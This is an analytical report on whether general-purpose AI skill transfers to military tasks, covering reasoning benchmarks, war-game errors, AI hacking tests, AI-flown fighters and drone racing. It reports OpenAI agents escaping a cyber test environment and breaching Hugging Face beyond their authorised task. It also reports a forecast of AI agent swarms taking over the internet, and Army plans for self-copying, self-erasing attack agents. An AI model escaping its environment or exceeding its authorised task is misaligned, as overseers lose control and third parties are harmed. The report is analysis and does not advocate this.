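Feng and colleagues suspected that rewarding only victory teaches a model rules of thumb that are useless outside the game, such as folding with a low card. They used GPT-4 to rate how abstract the reasoning in each game was, and gave wins with more abstract reasoning more weight in training. They also rewarded reasoning that developed from turn to turn. The new version scored 60 per cent on the test where the repeat of SPIRAL had scored 45. On a 2024 competition with 30 questions, it scored 20 per cent, compared with the original model's 10, a difference of three correct answers. Because GPT-4 guided the training, the improvement doesn't show what a model can learn from the games alone.

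The most informative comparison so far comes from *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026). They trained copies of one small model on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems, then tested them all on 3,100 new reasoning problems. The original model solved 56.04 per cent. Training on code raised this to 58.98 per cent, mathematics to 62.29 and games to 63.48. The games' small lead over mathematics was statistically reliable for these trained models, but each model was trained only once, so it is not known how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

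The same game training produced no measurable improvement on tasks that were harder and less similar to the training. Accuracy on mathematics competition problems went from 78.55 to 78.42 per cent. The success rate on one set of real software problems fell from 9.6 to 7.2 per cent, and on another it rose from 7.99 to 8.85 per cent. All these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

So language models can learn something from strategic games that helps them on other tasks, which gives some support to the deep view. But the effect was clearest on short puzzles with definite answers. The models were also small, with four to eight billion parameters, and none of the experiments tested a military task.

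### Performance in unfamiliar environments

Another way to test for general skill is to put a model in a situation it has not seen before. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must experiment to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, leading general-purpose models could solve almost none of its tasks. The best score was 0.50 per cent, according to the revised version of the benchmark's launch paper. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

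The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, 34 points more than at full effort on the standard harness.

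The 99.9 per cent score is real, but it can't be compared with results from the standard harness to measure progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared it with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the standard harness. The earlier model would also have scored higher with more memory. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described the effect of the same two features on its models. The higher score may still be more relevant to a buyer who wants to know what a finished product can do, since the product would probably include those features.

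A model's performance also depends on the format of the information it receives. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the survival game Craftax in three formats. It earned 11.4 per cent of the maximum reward with the map as a grid of symbols, 3.7 per cent with images and 0.3 per cent with a list of objects and coordinates. Each figure is an average of only five games, but the rules and the model were the same throughout. A headquarters could get very different results from one model depending on how its software presented the positions of friendly and enemy units.

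ARC-AGI-3 is some of the best evidence that general-purpose models can learn unfamiliar tasks quickly. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. The benchmark is weaker evidence about war, because its games have fixed goals and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't capture the complexity of the real world. Developers had known the format for six months before Astra's result and may have trained their models on similar games. The rise in scores could therefore partly reflect the broad training that the contingent view describes.

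### Errors when information is hidden

Combat also involves an opponent who hides. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested 15 language models in a two-player war game on a board of 13 by 7 squares. Each player sees only what is near its own units and buildings. Players can mine resources, build forces, negotiate and launch a nuclear weapon, and they win mainly by destroying the enemy base.

Over 54 matches, the models issued 5,258 orders, and the game rejected 295 of them, or 5.6 per cent, as illegal. In about 58 per cent of the rejected orders, the model was wrong about the state of the battlefield. It targeted a square it could not see, gave an order to a unit that no longer existed or attacked an enemy that had moved. These mistakes made up about 3 per cent of all orders. In the game, a player that gives such an order loses one of its three actions for the turn, but real troops might carry the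 order out.

The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that better memory could remove some of these errors, so they do not show a fixed limit on what language models can track. In Ricci's game, each model started afresh every turn. It received a description of the current board, the results of its last turn and a record of past messages, but had no memory of its earlier reasoning. The test also took place before Astra's release. No people played, so there is no human error rate for comparison.

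The ranking of the models means even less, because each played between three and 15 matches, against different opponents, and the rules changed several times during the study. Models that gave fewer illegal orders tended to win slightly more often, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest rate of illegal orders, 1.1 per cent, but lost three of its five matches.

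Nuclear launches decided 46 of the 54 matches. Ricci attributes much of this pattern to the rules, so it may not show that the models were unusually aggressive. A launch stayed secret until the end of the turn, and one unanswered launch won the game, so the loser had no warning and no chance to respond. The models also rejected 12 of 14 peace proposals and ignored another, but peace counted as a draw, which earned one point, while a win earned three.

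### Similar rates of progress, very different levels

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In METR's software tests, each doubling of a task's length typically multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would therefore complete about 35 per cent of tasks that take a person 200 minutes.

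METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to nine existing benchmarks and used a separate method for Tesla's driving software.

| Field | Level in 2025 | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | Horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every two to six months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
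| Tesla's self-driving system | Not directly comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | More than half correct on videos of about an hour | No reliable horizon, because longer videos were hardly harder |

Progress was roughly exponential in every field where METR could measure it, but the rates were similar only among tasks done entirely on a computer. Progress was much slower in driving, the one physical task in the comparison. A field that lags by a factor of 50 would reach today's leading level in about two years if it doubled every four months, but in more than nine years if it doubled every 20 months.

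METR warns that the individual figures are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts, so METR estimated how long people would take. The result for screen-based computer work also relied on very few tests.

METR has since updated its software figures without repeating the full comparison. Using an expanded set of tasks, METR (2026) again found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about four hours and 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under two hours to more than 20. Newer models have longer horizons. The same note says that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* METR expects the same across economically valuable work as a whole.

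### Estimating performance on untested military tasks

Because general-purpose models are uneven across fields, it is risky to rate a model's military skill as a whole. A better starting point is how closely a task resembles work that models have already done well. Writing software for a headquarters is close to existing tests, and so are many cyber operations. Deciding whether an enemy is withdrawing or preparing an ambush resembles those tests much less. METR notes that benchmarks barely cover the main skills of management, and a commander's job is more like management than competition mathematics.

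Untested tasks are also likely to be harder for AI than tested ones. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because researchers choose tasks that are easy to run and score, and these are also the easiest to train on. Its time horizons reflect what a newcomer could do in a given number of hours, without the background knowledge of an experienced employee or of an officer who has worked with the same brigade for two years.

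A low score today is poor evidence of a lasting barrier. A forecast based on models' ARC-AGI-3 results in March 2026 would have been badly wrong by September. Military forecasts need to account for both how well models perform a task now and how fast they are improving at it, and nobody has published either measure for most military tasks.

Armed forces could start to fill the gap in evidence on military tasks by giving the same staff exercise to 20 or 30 models of different strengths and to a group of officers. Comparing the models' results with their scores on other benchmarks would show roughly how closely performance on the exercise tracks general capability, and the officers' results would show how far the best model was from human performance. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would show how fast they improve. The sample should include a set of models released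 at about the same time, as well as older and newer ones, because otherwise the results might show only that newer models beat older ones.

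## What does AI's skill in cyber operations show about other kinds of military operation?

Of all military tasks, general-purpose AI has the strongest record in cyber operations, which attack, defend or spy on computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked their hacking skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. By December 2026, two models could take over a well-protected test network without human help. Such fast progress might mean that AI will also improve at other military tasks, or it might depend on features of hacking that few of those tasks share.

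### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI built a test called The Last Ones to see whether a model could carry out a whole attack instead of solving separate puzzles. The model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

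In a long chain of steps, small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing the whole chain. If every step of a 32-step attack were equally hard and one failure ended the attack, a model that succeeded at 96.3 per cent of steps would complete the attack about three times in ten, and one that succeeded at 98.4 per cent would complete it about six times in ten. In real attacks a model can retry a failed step, but the calculation helps to explain how, within months, models can go from rarely finishing an attack to usually finishing it. The same could happen in other military tasks that consist of many dependent steps.

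The simulated network had no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI's hardest test so far, Zero Energy, has stronger protection and no planted way in. The goal is to gain administrative control of the part of the network that holds a company's research. AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish, according to Mathur's *OpenAI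 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had to find their own route, so they formed theories about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those theories and built tools as needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. This is the part of the cyber record most relevant to other military work, because many tasks require someone to keep solving unfamiliar problems for hours.

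Zero Energy was still easier than a real operation against an alert enemy. Its computers had automated protection, but it had no security team to respond to an intrusion. AISI switched off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than intended. AISI also tested the models without their usual safeguards against misuse.

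Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the test network may be more secure than many real ones.

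### Other assessments of GPT-6 Astra, and a real breach

OpenAI had already announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and no earlier OpenAI model had reached it.

Outside testing supports the claim of a large advance, though not in every skill. The security company Irregular found that Astra could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 52 per cent on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Astra was much better than earlier models at breaking in but barely better at staying hidden, which many military operations need just as much.

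Astra also did much worse on recent security flaws than on older ones. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have been trained on information about the older ones. Either way, the perfect score overstates how well the model would do against an unfamiliar target.

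AI's skill in cyber operations extends to real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cyber test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by a US defence contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, describes the breach as a complete attack that AI carried out by itself, using previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face's network was not set up as an exercise, so the breach answers the objection that AI can only break into simulations. A single breach cannot show how often such attacks would succeed, and the agents went beyond their authorised task, which raises a separate question of control.

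### How AI compares with the best human hackers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) provides the closest comparison on a real network. Ten professionals and several AI agents searched a university network of about 8,000 machines for security flaws. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine genuine flaws and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. It cost as little as $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. But the AI agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces.

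NeuroGrid, a hacking competition held in November 2025, set the same 36 challenges for 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but at only 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, although the leading AI teams worked three to four times faster.

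*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by the developers of one AI agent, claims that puzzle contests of this kind had become "a solved game". It suggests that contests in which teams attack one another while defending their own systems would test adaptation better, and says that people still had the advantage in those. A more recent result also favours people. In July 2026 an AI system competed against human experts at Codegate, a South Korean hacking contest described in The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026). The system came 18th in the general division, according to 유 (2026) in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*.

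These contests all took place before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate what AI can do now. They also provide little information about the most skilled government hackers, who work in secret. AISI's figure of 20 hours for humans to complete The Last Ones is an estimate, not a measured time. On this evidence, AI is faster and cheaper than most professionals at many hacking tasks, but it is unknown whether the newest models are better than the best military teams.

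### Why cyber came early

Hacking has most of the features that make a task easier for AI to master. A model can practise many times because developers can reset a test network after every failure, and a computer can often check whether an attack worked, for example by testing whether the model has obtained a particular password. Hacking also suits language models because it needs no robot or sensor and their training data contains huge amounts of computer code.

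As AI models get better at programming in general, they also get better at hacking. AISI regards cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of such general improvements, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Models have progressed at similar rates on cyber and software tasks, which fits this explanation. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks at the same reliability.

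This is evidence of transfer between two closely related skills. The evidence for transfer to war in general would be much stronger if the same models had improved just as quickly at a task with little connection to code.

Cheap attempts also disappear when a real defender is watching. Suppose that each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and that the attacker can keep trying until a failure gives the operation away. If failures never alert the defender, the attacker will eventually succeed. If half of all failures do, the overall chance of success is:

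0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

If every failure alerts the defender, the chance of success is only 30 per cent. A model that seems sure to succeed in a test with unlimited attempts could therefore fail most of the time against a watchful enemy.

### Which other military tasks are similar

Writing software for weapons is the military task closest to cyber operations. A model can write code for a drone's navigation system, run automatic tests and correct its mistakes, much as it does with commercial software. The tests can't cover everything, because the drone must also fly in wind and under jamming, but most of the work happens on a computer.

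Logistics shares many features with cyber operations. A program can check whether a supply plan exceeds the available fuel, vehicles or storage space, and a model can easily try thousands of versions. But the check depends on accurate records, and units may report their stocks wrongly. The enemy may also destroy a bridge that the plan relies on.

Intelligence analysis is more mixed. Models can translate intercepted messages or count vehicles in satellite images, and people can check a sample of the results. Models can also combine records that reveal little separately. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom imagined an AI system that used maintenance, supply and deployment data to predict which units would have readiness problems over the next 60 days. People could check that prediction after the 60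 days. But an analyst judging whether an enemy leader is bluffing may never learn the answer, and the enemy may have planted some of the evidence.

Electronic warfare, the jamming, deception and detection of radio and radar signals, is less like ordinary programming than cyber operations are. Engineers can simulate signals well and measure whether a jammer blocks a known receiver. But armed forces keep the details of their equipment secret, so training data about an enemy's radar will be scarce. Using a new jamming method also gives the enemy a chance to study it and prepare a defence.

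Holding a town or crossing a defended river has almost none of these features. Attempts kill people and destroy equipment, and the outcome depends on weather, morale and an enemy whose plans nobody can copy into a simulator. AI's success at hacking is therefore little reason to expect it to direct such operations well. It is a fairly good reason to expect rapid progress in software and logistics, though this is an inference from the nature of the work and still needs direct tests.

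### From a break-in to a military effect

A break-in gives an attacker access to a computer system, but a military effect is a change in what the enemy's forces can do, such as the failure of a radar during an air raid. To turn access into that effect, the attacker must find the computers the radar depends on, learn how to disrupt them, stay hidden until the raid and then keep the radar out of action long enough.

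Each stage can fail even after a successful break-in. An attacker who controls the office network at an air base might be able to read the flight schedule but be unable to stop aircraft taking off. Deleting maintenance records might ground some aircraft until staff restored the records from backups. Grounding them could matter greatly if an attack came within hours, but hardly at all if it came the following week.

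Zero Energy tested only the break-in, since it ended when a model gained administrative control. AISI's Cooling Tower test comes closer to testing a physical effect because it includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview got stuck in the test's ordinary office systems before reaching the operational technology. A month later, a newer version completed the test in three of ten attempts. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower had no active defenders.

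AI-enabled attacks have already disrupted public services. In late 2026, an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions put some of its online services out of action for days, Engadget reports. This was serious for the people who used them, but temporarily disrupting government services falls far short of preventing an army from fighting.

### Could speed and scale make cyber conflict decisive?

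Cyber conflict has rarely produced quick victories. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war, explains why in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Spies and hackers infiltrate an opponent's institutions and manipulate them from within, so they depend on the same networks and organisations that they exploit. Such conflict therefore tends to be drawn out and ambiguous. Lindsay asks whether AI would make it more effective or merely more complicated.

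Secrecy is part of the difficulty. A hacker has access only until the victim notices it or closes the security gap, so one who causes obvious damage often cannot cause more. The attacker may also be unsure whether the damage will occur as planned, which makes it risky for a commander to send aircraft assuming a radar will fail.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger reaches a similar conclusion in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He considers cyber operations the most plausible area in which a very advanced AI could significantly outperform people. But he points out that cyberattacks have never disabled an opponent's society as a whole, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use its full capabilities. Organisations have also taken precautions against human hackers that would limit AI hackers.

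This history comes mostly from a period when skilled people had to do most of the work. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects hostile actors' goals to stay much the same, but considers it highly likely that AI will lead them to operate faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The increase fits the prediction, though some of it could come from better detection or reporting.

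Anthropic's Dario Amodei expressed a much stronger version of this view in September 2026, when he warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Nobody has demonstrated this capability, and the forecast period has not yet ended.

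AI's effect on cyber conflict depends largely on why that conflict has been slow. If the main obstacle was a shortage of experts, AI could remove it, and a force could then prepare access to hundreds of networks at once and quickly replace any access it lost. AI would help less if the main obstacles were uncertain effects and defenders who repair their systems.

Attacking many targets also helps with some aims more than others. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of breaking into any one network could expect about 30 successes against 100 similar networks, enough to cause widespread disruption, but a commander who needs one particular air-defence network to fail on a particular night still has only a 30 per cent chance. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix their own flaws, so faster attacks need not give the attacker a lasting advantage.

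### Disabling an opponent's weapons

An AI that is skilled only at hacking might still change the outcome of a battle. A force that could switch off its opponent's missiles, drones or communications would have less need for superior tactics. This is the most direct way skill at hacking could matter beyond cyber operations.

The US Army is seeking software that could attack targets on an enemy's network. Biddle (2026) obtained documents about the programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, and brought it to public attention in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. In July 2026, a public notice asked companies to propose a tool that could move through computer systems by itself and "neutralize" targets, which the programme's documents define as disabling them temporarily or permanently, or deleting them. The documents also describe agents that copy themselves to nearby computers and tablets and then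 erase themselves. Help Net Security notes that nobody outside the programme knows whether it has produced a working tool.

Weapons are harder to hack than the office computers in most tests. Many run specialised software that is absent from public training data, and some are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Weisiger argues that even a far more advanced AI would have no reliable way to cross an air gap. The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to work in air-gapped environments, but the scenario it presented to companies begins after someone has loaded the agent onto a laptop. Getting the agent onto that laptop could still require a spy, a careless employee or a compromised supplier.

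An attacker may find it easier to disable what a weapon depends on than the weapon itself. Missile batteries need spare parts, target information and orders, and some of these may depend on more ordinary networks. Disrupting those networks could delay a battery without touching the missile's own software, though the crew might continue with radios, paper records or local stocks.

An attack's purpose determines how complete it must be. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each of 50 launchers, independently of the others. On average, 2.5 launchers would survive, and the loss of the rest could decide a conventional battle. But the chance of disabling all 50 would be 7.7 per cent, so if the launchers carried nuclear weapons, the attacker would probably face retaliation from at least one. Shared software would change these odds, because all the launchers might be disabled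 through a single flaw or protected by a single repair.

Any lead in these capabilities could also be short-lived. Haigh expects models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's to become openly available during 2027, because AISI has found that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by four to six months. An armed force that relies heavily on software, including its own AI agents, also gives its opponents more systems to attack.

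### Military use of cyber agents

US Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks networks for the Army, began developing AI agents for a few specialised jobs in April 2026. By October, it had planned a full Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts and support staff, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The agents work on both attack and defence. More than 100 companies applied to a separate Army programme, Project Griffin, which is seeking agents that can detect malicious activity on Army networks and respond to it on their own.

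The US Army reports that AI agents save large amounts of time on cyber work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). MeriTalk reported that another agent, used with the Army's 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. These are the military's own claims about speed, and they don't show whether the agents' work was as accurate or whether it improved the outcome of any operation.

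Army Cyber Command still keeps people involved in all of this work. Human teams check the agents' output daily, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised. The public description of the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project points towards much greater independence, since it requires an agent that "must operate with minimal human oversight".

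## Can AI fly and fight in the physical world as well as it does in simulation?

AI systems usually learn to fly in simulation, because learning by trial and error involves many crashes. The same skill then has to work in a real aircraft, where sensors are imperfect and the air doesn't behave exactly as it does in the simulator. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap. Fighter jets and racing drones provide the best public evidence on the size of this gap, because AI has flown both against highly skilled human pilots.

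### A perfect score in simulated dogfights

DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight companies had built AI pilots for a simulated F-16 fighter and entered them in a tournament of dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). Some entries followed hand-written rules and others learned by trial and error. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entry that had several trained policies, each specialised for a different part of a fight, and switched between them as the fight went on.

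The winning AI pilot came from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland. It scored 213 kills against the other programs and lost 16 times. It then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", and won all five fights, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Banger had watched its fights against the other programs and tried to evade the same attacks. He survived longer than most of the programs had but never fired a shot.

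Heron's program often hit its opponents the first time the two aircraft flew towards each other, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. Scharre notes that such head-on gun attacks are almost impossible for people, and that training rules forbid them because the aircraft might collide. Banger therefore faced an attack that human pilots don't practise. In combat, an enemy's AI pilot would have no reason to follow the training rules.

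The conditions of the contest also favoured the AI. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that each program received perfect information about its own aircraft and its opponent's. Instead of firing a realistic gun, a pilot scored damage by pointing a one-degree cone, 3,000 feet long, at the target. At its far end the cone was about 52 feet across, slightly more than the length of an F-16. Two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour would cover that distance in 1.7 seconds. In so short a time, a program that knows the exact position of both aircraft has a large advantage over a person looking through a virtual-reality headset. One condition did help Banger, who sat in a chair and felt none of the high g-forces of a real dogfight.

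The AI pilots also had more freedom than they would in a real jet. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they had not yet learned to follow combat training rules or the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. The 5–0 result is strong evidence that AI can handle an aircraft extremely well when it knows where everything is, but little evidence about whether it can find an enemy in the first place. DARPA officials said during the event that AI was still a long way from taking over in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

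### AI at the controls of real fighters

DARPA continued the work in its Air Combat Evolution programme, using the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that different software can fly it. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) describes 12 flights in December 2022 in which AI flew the real aircraft against simulated opponents. In September 2023 the X-62A flew its first dogfights against a real F-16 with a human pilot. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the two aircraft came within half a mile of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that there were 21 test flights in all.

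The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off, but AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is a useful safety result, because an AI pilot that ignored its limits at such speeds could have killed several people.

Officials have never disclosed who won. When reporters asked, programme manager Ryan Hefron said the tests were meant to show that the team could safely try out AI in air combat, according to Defense One (2024). He said the AI had "performed well". Without a public score from the real flights to compare with the 5–0 result in simulation, nobody outside the programme can tell how much of the AI's advantage remained when it had to fly a real jet within safety limits.

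Some later work on the X-62A concerned those limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that uses control barrier functions, a mathematical way of keeping a moving system inside a safe region. Suppose the aircraft must stay above a minimum altitude. A simple rule would be:

maximum rate of descent = 0.1 × height above the limit

The software restricts how fast an aircraft can descend as it approaches a minimum altitude. For example, an aircraft 1,000 metres above the minimum could descend at 100 metres a second, but one 100 metres above it could descend at only 10. The software changes the pilot's commands only when they would break this rule. It passed all 14 flight tests in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Because a human gave the commands, the tests show that the limits hold but not how well an AI pilot would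 fight within them.

The dogfights had also left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, pointed out that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors, fly in contested environments or face uncooperative opponents. In 2023 the AI had to outfly a real aircraft without having to find it. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers often replace sensors with simulated data so they can solve one problem at a time.

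The sensor gap began to close in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the X-62A intercepted a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, using an infrared sensor that tracked the T-38's heat. Real sensor readings are noisy and sometimes ambiguous, so this was harder than following perfect data. But Lockheed Martin built both the AI and the sensor, and it published no failure rate. It also did not report that the T-38's crew had tried to escape or deceive the system.

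In June 2025 two European companies, Saab of Sweden and Helsing of Germany, reported similar tests in which Helsing's AI flew a Gripen E fighter in mock combat beyond visual range, where pilots detect the enemy only with sensors and fight with missiles. One of the three flights was against a real Gripen D. Here too, the account comes from the companies that made the aircraft and the AI.

In the United States, AI pilots have since moved from one experimental aircraft to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the onboard pilot hand over control with a switch. By September, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. DARPA's next goal is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side, which depends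 less on precise steering and more on deciding which radar contact is an enemy and what the enemy intends. James Valpiani, then a DARPA programme manager, said "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI" in such fights.

The US Air Force is already developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an uncrewed fighter fired a real AMRAAM air-to-air missile in July 2026. In October another model, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, made its first fully autonomous flight. *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. These are milestones in building the aircraft, but flying a route and launching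 a missile are much easier than defeating a capable enemy.

### How drone racers narrowed the gap

Unlike the fighter tests, drone racing has published results of AI competing against people. Human racers steer small four-rotor drones through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. An AI racer has to work out its position and speed while flying at the drone's physical limits.

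Flying a drone is much easier for AI when it is given the drone's exact position. In June 2022, researchers in Zurich raced an AI drone against three human champions. Motion-capture cameras around the arena gave the AI drone its position, while the human pilots had only their video. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that the AI drone beat all three, partly because it could safely pass closer to the edges of the gates.

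*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that had to rely on its own sensors. Swift combined camera images with motion readings to estimate where the drone was, and a neural network turned that estimate into steering commands. The network learned in simulation, where it earned rewards for moving towards the next gate and keeping it in view.

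A network trained only in this way flew badly on the real drone, because the drone didn't move exactly as the simulated one did and its estimates of its own position contained errors. The researchers flew the drone around the real track and recorded both its estimates and its true position, which they measured with motion-capture cameras. The errors in movement were largely predictable, while the errors in perception were partly random. The researchers built a statistical model of each kind, added both to the simulator and trained the network further. The drone then raced without any outside help.

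Swift won 15 of 25 races against the same three champions and set the fastest time by half a second. If Swift and its opponents were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 races about 21 per cent of the time, so the record is stronger evidence that Swift races at champion level than that it is better than the champions. Some of Swift's advantages were physical, such as its reaction time of about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot. However, its camera took only a quarter as many pictures per second as the pilots' cameras.

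The researchers still controlled some of the conditions in Zurich, but at the Abu Dhabi race in April 2025 the organisers designed the drone and the track, and banned motion capture at every stage. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which used one camera and a motion sensor, and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

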